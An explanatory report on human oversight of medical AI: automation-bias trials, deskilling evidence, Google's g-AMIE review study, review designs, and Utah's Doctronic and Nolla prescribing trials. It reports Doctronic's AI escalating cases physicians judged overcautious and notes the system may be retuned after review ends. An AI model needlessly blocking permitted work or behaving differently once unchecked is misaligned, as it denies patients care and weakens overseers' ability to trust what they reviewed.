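Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician received six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Physicians whose advice had no added errors chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with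 76.1% for the other group.

If the second group did as well as the first on its three clean cases, it must have been right on about 62% of the flawed ones. That is better than the radiologists did, but it overstates how well reviewers would do if they all read the AI's answer. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so its advice could not have misled the rest.

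Dentists seem to be affected too. The general dentists in Amsterdam found less decay when they used software that itself missed much of it.

Some designs help reviewers more than others. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of its 72 physicians also saw a traffic-light rating of the advice for each case, based on assessments by three language models from different developers. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. A practice could add a similar check fairly cheaply, but the checking models would need to avoid missing the same errors as the first model.

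Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explaining an AI's answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more. The format may matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, which describes an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Doctors are used to such lists, and AMIE gave the Boston clinic one for every patient.

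### How often they overrule correct advice

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In Dratsch's study, when the suggested grade was right, readers still gave a different one about 18% to 20% of the time. Mammogram grades involve some judgement, so part of this may be ordinary disagreement between radiologists. If all of it counts as error, *f* is roughly four times the 5% in the example. The break-even accuracy would then be about 72% for the very experienced readers and 49% for the inexperienced ones. If the AI were more accurate than that, their review would make the grades less accurate.

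In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answers. Across 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The study measured how AI sways people, not how well people correct AI, but it is still evidence against the idea that doctors are safe from automation bias if they write down their own answers first. Time pressure did not make the experts give way to the AI more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

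Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets were no more willing than the public to take good advice. A practice that trains its doctors to be suspicious of AI might see *c* and *f* rise together.

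The most cited medical example is a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

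The physicians were solving the case with a chatbot available, not reviewing GPT-4's answer, so this result is weaker evidence that doctors override good advice than people often claim. A doctor who asks the chatbot one narrow question never sees the answer that would have scored 92%. Many participants in studies of this kind had never used such a system, according to the BMJ Digital Health & AI article *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). Later trials have found better results for doctors working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance when patient information arrived in stages.

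### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A doctor who reviews AI decisions well today may get worse at it after years of relying on AI. The main evidence for deskilling is a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The study covered only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

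This is a large drop, but the study did not assign patients or doctors at random. The total number of colonoscopies rose from about 800 to about 1,400 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have changed. Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only about 25% of procedures, which is below the earlier rate without AI and hard to explain by deskilling alone. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The study is a reason to measure deskilling, but it does not establish how fast or how often it happens.

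In the meantime, practices can follow the advice in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) to decide which skills their staff should keep using without the software and set aside time for that. With little extra work, a dentist might read every tenth set of bitewings before turning the software on. Comparing her readings with the software's would also show whether they miss the same things.

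### Emanuel, Khosla and the case against review

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla use these findings to argue against human review in general. They claim that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five mental tasks, from taking a history to managing chronic disease, and they expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians' skills decline. They argue that once AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who corrects it will make care worse.

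*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Working together improved results when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for physicians and AI together over AI alone. The essay draws an analogy with chess, where teams of people and computers were strong for some years, but computers alone had overtaken the best teams by 2017.

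The essay attributes the pattern to deskilling and to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a computer's advice even when they know it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among experts. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

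The formula supports him if the AI is 99.9% accurate, but nobody has shown that AI is anywhere near that accurate with real patients. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), one of the essay's main examples is a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. At 60% accuracy, the reviewer in the example above would help a great deal, but real doctors are unlikely to correct 40% of the AI's mistakes, as she does, on cases this hard. Internal medicine physicians who tried a subset of them got only 15.9% right. If reviewers corrected 5% of the AI's mistakes and spoiled 5% of its correct answers, their review would do harm whenever the AI was right more than half the time, as o3 was in this test.

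The essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Dental AI is also best at reading images, so even by the essay's reasoning a dentist has little reason to stop checking the software's marks. The essay is less careful with contrary evidence. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, and the essay dismisses it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet it relies on the 2024 trial of GPT-4, which is also out of date. Two of its four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides AI-based primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

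In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't show that involving a physician makes the decision more accurate.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a better objection, drawn from decades of attempts to improve hospitals. Most of the studies measure steps in care, such as whether the diagnosis or choice of test was right, and hospitals have often improved such measures without making patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The same criticism applies to one of the essay's few results from real patients, in which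 an AI system at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles gave the best treatment recommendation in 77.1% of 461 cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. Those better recommendations may not have led to better recoveries. Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he attributes to a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds it entirely plausible that doctors will override AI and make things worse, though he sees little use in arguing about forecasts. A reader's comment under his post points out that somebody has already checked the facts in a written case, so the doctor has no false information to correct. In a practice, she may be the only one who asks whether the patient still takes a drug listed in the record. The chess analogy also fails here because both players can see the whole board. A doctor has information the AI lacks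 if she can examine the patient, but not if she only reads the AI's summary.

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California San Francisco, expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI. The JAMA essay names him as an opponent because his book *A Giant Leap* puts such care in the top tier and AI alone in medicine's "economy class". In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), an interview that predates the essay, he compared AI care to flying coach and described it as safe, generally effective, perhaps more convenient, and not very personal. He expects AI to manage most people's cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, with a doctor available for complex cases, while patients who can pay more see a person.

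Wachter and Emanuel disagree less than this suggests. In the same interview, Wachter acknowledged that patients who pay for a human doctor may get no better clinical results. He also defends basic AI care because many people with poor insurance can't get an appointment now. Their alternative to AI alone may be the emergency room, and a rule that a doctor must approve every decision could keep them waiting for care the AI could have given safely. His doubts are about timing, since he expects AI to replace no doctors in the next five to ten years and notes that his own hospital can't hire radiologists fast enough.

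### Approval before the patient hears the plan

Google has tested the strictest kind of review in detail. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of the chatbot AMIE. It interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or any advice specific to them. A second AI agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites it if it contains such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, the findings, a list of likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

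A physician then opens the case on a screen that shows the whole conversation beside the note. She can edit any part of the note or the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She doesn't have to be present during the interview, so she can review cases whenever she has time.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times with different interviewers: g-AMIE, a family doctor with a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician associate. Each interviewer followed the same rules and wrote a first draft. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them. Independent physicians then rated the combined result of draft and review as good more often for g-AMIE (68.3%) than for the doctors (35.0%) or the nurse practitioners and physician associates (43.3%).

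The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios (four cases), reduced it in 21.7% (13 cases) and left it unchanged in the other 43 cases. When the draft came from one of the clinicians, edits improved the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Reviewers helped the weaker drafts and harmed the stronger ones, as in the meta-analysis. Part of this could be a statistical effect, since a draft that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise.

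The physicians did consistently correct g-AMIE's factual errors, at least one of which could have been serious. The chatbot had overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch that kind of mistake by reading the conversation. Physicians also added warnings about when to seek urgent care and improved the follow-up plans. They did worst when they changed g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was already good. Reviewers might therefore do more good by concentrating on facts, warnings and follow-up, and changing the diagnosis only for a stated reason.

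Reviewers could not correct some problems because they had no answers to questions that G-AMIE hadn't asked. It asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers had listed. The clinicians asked about fewer, and even a good doctor wouldn't be expected to ask about all of them. In interviews, several physicians wanted an easier way to contact the patient themselves.

Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. At that rate, a 20-minute consultation would become a review of about 12 minutes, which is still far too long for one doctor to supervise hundreds of patients a day. Physicians also found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. The study has the usual limits of a simulation. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, and Google's parent company paid for the research.

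### Choosing when the clinician looks

A practice can have a clinician approve the AI's decisions in advance, review them afterwards, check a sample, or see only the cases that the AI hands over.

| Form of review | What the clinician sees | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Every case | Can stop an error before it reaches the patient | Slow, and approval may become automatic |
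| Afterwards | Every case, once the AI has acted | No delay for the patient | Too late for harm that happens quickly |
| By sample | A random share of cases | Measures how often the AI is wrong | Leaves most patients unchecked |
| By escalation | Cases that meet set conditions | Saves time for doubtful cases | Misses errors that nothing flags |

Some services already combine AI replies with human review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. Mo replies to patients directly, while a family doctor rates every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

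Human review after an AI has acted suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as renewing a cholesterol drug for someone who still has a week's supply. A reviewer who takes fifteen minutes can still correct bad advice about a rash in time, but may be too late for a patient who has been told that chest pain can wait.

Checking a random sample of an AI's decisions helps a practice estimate its error rate, but can miss rare, dangerous errors. Suppose an AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor checks a random 100. If 2% of the renewals are wrong, she will see about two errors, and more if the software gets worse after an update. But if only two of the 2,000 are dangerous, there is about a 10% chance that her sample includes either of them. A practice can start by checking every case and move to samples once it knows the error rate, as Utah's trials of AI prescribing are meant to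 do.

Having an AI escalate some cases to a doctor can produce more correct decisions than having her review all of them or none. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and escalates 200, including 60 of its 100 errors. If the doctor corrects 40% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the correct answers, 917 patients end up with the right decision. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases, she would do five times the work and the total would be 895. If the AI picked the 200 cases at random, the total would be 899, one fewer than with no review. The benefit therefore depends on whether the AI is less certain when it is wrong, and in Boston AMIE's uncertainty fell about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Fixed conditions for escalation, such as a swollen jaw or a new symptom, don't depend on the AI's confidence.

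Clinicians may also misread the absence of an AI prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made clinicians less accurate. Hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. Perhaps they took the lack of an alert as reassurance. Clinicians who had used AI at work before did not show the effect. A system that hands over a case should therefore indicate that it has not reached a decision, and why.

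### Reviewer time and approval in bulk

All these forms of review depend on the clinician actually checking the AI's work. Suppose a family doctor finds 120 AI-drafted prescription renewals waiting at the end of the day. Reviewing them would take four hours at two minutes each, or 20 minutes at ten seconds each, which is enough time to read the drug and the dose but not to look up the last kidney test. If she uses a button that approves all 120 at once, she corrects no errors and spoils no correct answers, so *c* and *f* are both zero and the accuracy after review is the same as the AI's own, even though the patients have waited all day for her approval.

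The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took a little extra work. Many approval screens also make correction harder, because reviewers can accept a plan with one click but must type an explanation to reject it. A practice could ask for a short reason either way, at least for drugs that can do serious harm, and show the relevant test result beside the button.

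Bulk approval is also unfair to the doctor. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to make a physician the check on an AI that was right the last 20 times, when a patient will sue her if it is wrong the next time. An owner who gives her ten seconds per case saves money by relying on the AI while her name stays on the decision. In California, giving her so little time would probably also violate the duty under AB 1979 to preserve her ability to judge.

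The practice can test whether its reviewers improve on the AI's decisions. It can slip a few cases with known errors into a test queue, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, and count how many the doctor catches. It can also have a second clinician look at a sample of the decisions she overruled, without being told which answer was hers and which was the AI's. The first test estimates *c*, and the second helps estimate *f*. A small office will get only rough numbers. If a doctor catches eight of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. But if she catches none, the owner knows that the practice is already relying on the AI alone.

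## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions for its residents. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions. Doctors check every renewal at first, and fewer as the trial goes on. Utah has since let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to prescribe acne treatment to patients who have never had that treatment.

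### How the sandbox waives the licensing rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily waives specific rules so that a company can test a product on real users. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each waiver, and for medical products that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Practising or retired clinicians from outside the office review each medical proposal first.

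The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. It allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals, and the Division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the company for them. The AI doesn't receive a licence. The office or Doctronic can end the contract at any time and for any reason, after which the ban applies again. The first 12-month term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

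Each renewal reaches the pharmacy under a licensed physician's name. In its FAQ, the office presents this as a guarantee that a licensed person remains accountable, and adds that the standards for licensed professionals are "untouched". But in the contract, the Division promises not to discipline a physician solely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but the state has partly given up a board's power to end a career, which is one of the main reasons to trust a licensed prescriber.

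In return, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their information and where they can complain. It may not sell their data or use it for advertising. Every month it reports how many renewals the AI approved and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report any patient harm it learns of.

The signed contract contains no insurance clause, but under the FAQ, companies must now either insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI before they enrol patients. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Self-insurance protects patients only if the company still has money when they claim, which is far from certain with a start-up.

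### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left. He opens a free account on Doctronic's website and verifies his identity through an outside company. He photographs the pill bottle, and the software reads the label and checks that the name on it is his.

Next, the system looks him up in Surescripts, a national network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, the chatbot confirms how much he takes and for what condition, then asks whether the drug is working, what else he takes, and whether he has had side effects or has any allergies. It also asks about recent illnesses, blood tests and relevant symptoms, which for amlodipine might include swollen ankles.

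The AI compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy the patient chose, subject to any physician review required at the time. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it escalates the case. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

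These checks are good at catching impostors and outdated prescriptions but weaker at assessing the patient's current health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but a dispensing record doesn't, including laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes of a decision to stop the drug. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so the man could truthfully say he feels well even if his dose has been too low for a year.

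### Which drugs the AI may renew

The original list has 192 entries, from vitamins and common painkillers to statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. Two entries, chlorhexidine (for gum disease) and sodium fluoride, would be familiar to a dental practice. The list excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office's memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

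That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and several diuretics, and doctors ordinarily order periodic blood tests for patients taking any of these. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for metformin. The list therefore only partly leaves out the drugs for which full medical records matter most, though the memorandum gives their exclusion as a reason Doctronic has less need for those records.

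The list also included blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the news agency AP that these can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, from the list.

### From checking every case to checking a few

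Under the signed contract, a physician would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The office later changed the first step so that each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement, because the office would have learned little about blood thinners from 250 renewals that were mostly for cholesterol tablets. The contract lists the drugs in nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all nine can advance.

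Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in that phase, whereas the contract requires a physician to review every case. The contract requires Doctronic to report certain rates, such as how often the AI and physicians agree, but sets no minimums.

### The first five months

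In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of Doctronic's trial. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of these escalations were overcautious.

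| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Physician disagreed | 65, wanting more information | 87, finding it overcautious |
| Total | 720 | 280 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and would have renewed the prescriptions in most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the AI's recommendations, so neither would have approved about 22 of the 720. The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of the 655 undisputed renewals to a second physician.

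The 65 cases matter more in the second phase, when prescriptions will go to the pharmacy before any physician reads the file. It is harder to ask a patient to wait for a blood test once they have collected a 90-day supply.

The office is in no hurry to reduce overcautious escalations like these 87, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes it as welcoming caution in a new system. But Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does so after the first phase, the version that acts alone will be less cautious than the one physicians checked. The office could require a new round of full review after any such change.

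Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and gives no number of cases. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic's analysis rated no disagreement between the AI and a physician above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

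### Doctronic's 500-case study

Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence came from a study of a different task, which compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Company scientists wrote the paper with Doctronic's two founders, and AP reports that nobody independent had reviewed it.

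The AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis in roughly 95 visits but about the treatment in only four. So in around 90 visits they named different illnesses and still recommended much the same thing. This is plausible in urgent care, where a patient with a cold and one with mild sinusitis may both be told to rest and take a painkiller. The 99.2% agreement on treatment is therefore weak evidence about the AI's judgement, since almost any sensible plan would have matched. The four visits where the treatments differed might be the most informative in the study.

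The AI and the clinician can agree on a diagnosis and both be wrong. When their diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's to be better in 36.1% of cases, which suggests that some of the mismatches were the clinician's mistakes. In the rest, the reviewers did not prefer the AI's diagnosis.

Urgent care is also a poor test of renewals, because a patient with a new cough needs a diagnosis, while a patient renewing amlodipine already has one and needs someone to notice whether anything has changed since the last visit. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. His criticism seems fair, because Doctronic could have tested its AI on old renewal requests without sending anything to a pharmacy.

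### The medical board's call for a halt

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic wrote that the project would let the medical board learn from the experience, and promised to share its results with it. Yet the board heard about the trial only after it had begun. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The letter is dated 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), but AP dates it to March, perhaps because Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office, discussed the trial with the board at its meeting that month.

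The board members argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. Without one, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting them.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. They also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The reply answers the board's concern about the first phase well, but is weaker on the later phases, when patients will get their drugs before a physician reviews the renewal,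 or without any physician review. The American College of Physicians focused on that change in its own letter, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

In response to the protest, the state set up a joint working group with the board, and the AI office considered in its memorandum of 6 May whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. It rejected a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no record to retrieve. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why.

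The memorandum also proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the AI would ask the patient about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent use of aspirin and any planned surgery. If the patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days, and recent laboratory results would have to be on file. These rules directly address Smith's concern about bleeding.

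It is less clear how many of the proposals took effect. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists changes including outside validation of Doctronic's data, better use of medical records and clearer terms on liability. For individual drugs, it mentions only one removal and a "clarification of process". The memorandum had also included a request that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office's FAQ now states that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

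### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's trial goes further than renewing prescriptions because no clinician has diagnosed the patient or chosen a drug beforehand. According to KSL, a Utah broadcaster, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the images and recommends a treatment. Patients then check in every week, and Nolla's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working.

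Utah allows the AI to prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Many people with acne are teenagers, so the age limit excludes a large part of the likely market. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13.

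According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage before it goes to a pharmacy. To reach the second stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. In the third stage, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported injury or disagreement. Nolla must report a severe injury within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous service and restores full physician review.

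Fadul gave KSL figures of 100 patients for the first stage and about 500 for the second. According to the FAQ, the AI must get good results over "hundreds of cases" before it can leave the first stage. The two accounts are consistent only if each patient has several prescriptions.

The 95% threshold is an improvement on Doctronic's contract, which has no pass mark. But whether an AI meets it can depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's AI would fail if agreement meant matching the first physician (91%) and pass if it meant matching either physician (97%).

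The other trials are more limited or less developed:

- Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs.
- August AI runs a renewal service like Doctronic's. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reports that it will have better access to medical records, inspection by outside evaluators, and a formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription.
- Expect Fitness offers physical therapy to women who are recovering from childbirth or have incontinence. AI helps with the first assessment and the treatment plan, so that a few remote therapists can treat more patients.

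Utah has also signed agreements with its two big hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report what they find. Margaret Busse, head of the state's Department of Commerce, expects most patients in Utah to encounter the AI through these systems. The hospitals could also supply evidence about harm, which the other trials lack, because they treat many of the patients whom a bad prescription would hurt.

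### What the safeguards can detect

Suppose 500 patients use one of these services and none suffers serious harm. If each patient's true chance of serious harm is *p*, the chance that all 500 avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so this result rules out only rates higher than that. The same calculation gave the 3% limit for AMIE's 100 conversations in Boston. Statisticians approximate the limit as 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event, which they call the rule of three.

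If Doctronic renewed prescriptions for 100,000 patients a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean serious harm to about 600 of them, which would be disastrous for a routine service. The real rate is probably much lower, but 500 patients are too few to show that. After 250 prescriptions in one group of drugs, the limit is 1.2%. Utah's first phase can therefore expose an AI that is dangerous in one case out of 50, but will usually miss one that is dangerous in one out of 1,000.

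Agreement rates are uncertain too. If physicians agree with an AI in 95 of 100 cases, its true agreement rate could be between about 89% and 98%. An AI with a true rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and one with a true rate of 95% would fall short almost four times in ten. With 300 cases, the AI with the 90% rate would have well under a 1% chance of reaching 95%. That is a good reason to hold Nolla to the state's "hundreds of cases" rather than Fadul's first 100 patients.

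More cases would not solve every problem, because the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a woman takes apixaban and her kidneys have started to fail, so the drug is building up in her blood. She reports feeling well, and the AI approves her renewal. The physician reads the same answers, has no recent kidney test, and approves it too. The trial counts this as agreement, so a system could score 100% while repeating every oversight that busy physicians commonly make.

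The physicians also see the AI's recommendation before they judge it, which makes automation bias more likely, and they work for the company that wants the trial to succeed. Utah could have outside physicians judge some cases without knowing what the AI recommended. It could also compare each renewal with later laboratory results to see whether the decision had been safe.

Injuries may go unrecorded as well. Doctronic has to report harm that it becomes aware of, but a patient with internal bleeding will go to an emergency room, where the staff may not know or ask who renewed the prescription. Several serious incidents could therefore go unreported because nobody connected them to the AI. Matching the names of Doctronic's patients against hospital admissions, with their consent, would be a much better check. It would need a comparison group, since some people on blood thinners bleed even when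 an attentive doctor manages their treatment.

### Access and cost against risk

Supporters of the trials point first to the harm patients already suffer. The AI office's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed kills about 125,000 Americans each year and costs the health system $100 billion to $300 billion. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal wouldn't help them. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

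The memorandum also points out that in many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests and spends little time on each. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. When a patient's real alternative is a rushed approval or no drug at all, comparing Doctronic with an attentive family doctor who knows the patient would be unfair.

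The comparison has limits, even according to the memorandum. A pharmacist may know the patient and can see whether they look unwell. An emergency refill is also meant to cover a gap, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The memorandum also describes long-term illness as the area where missing records matter most.

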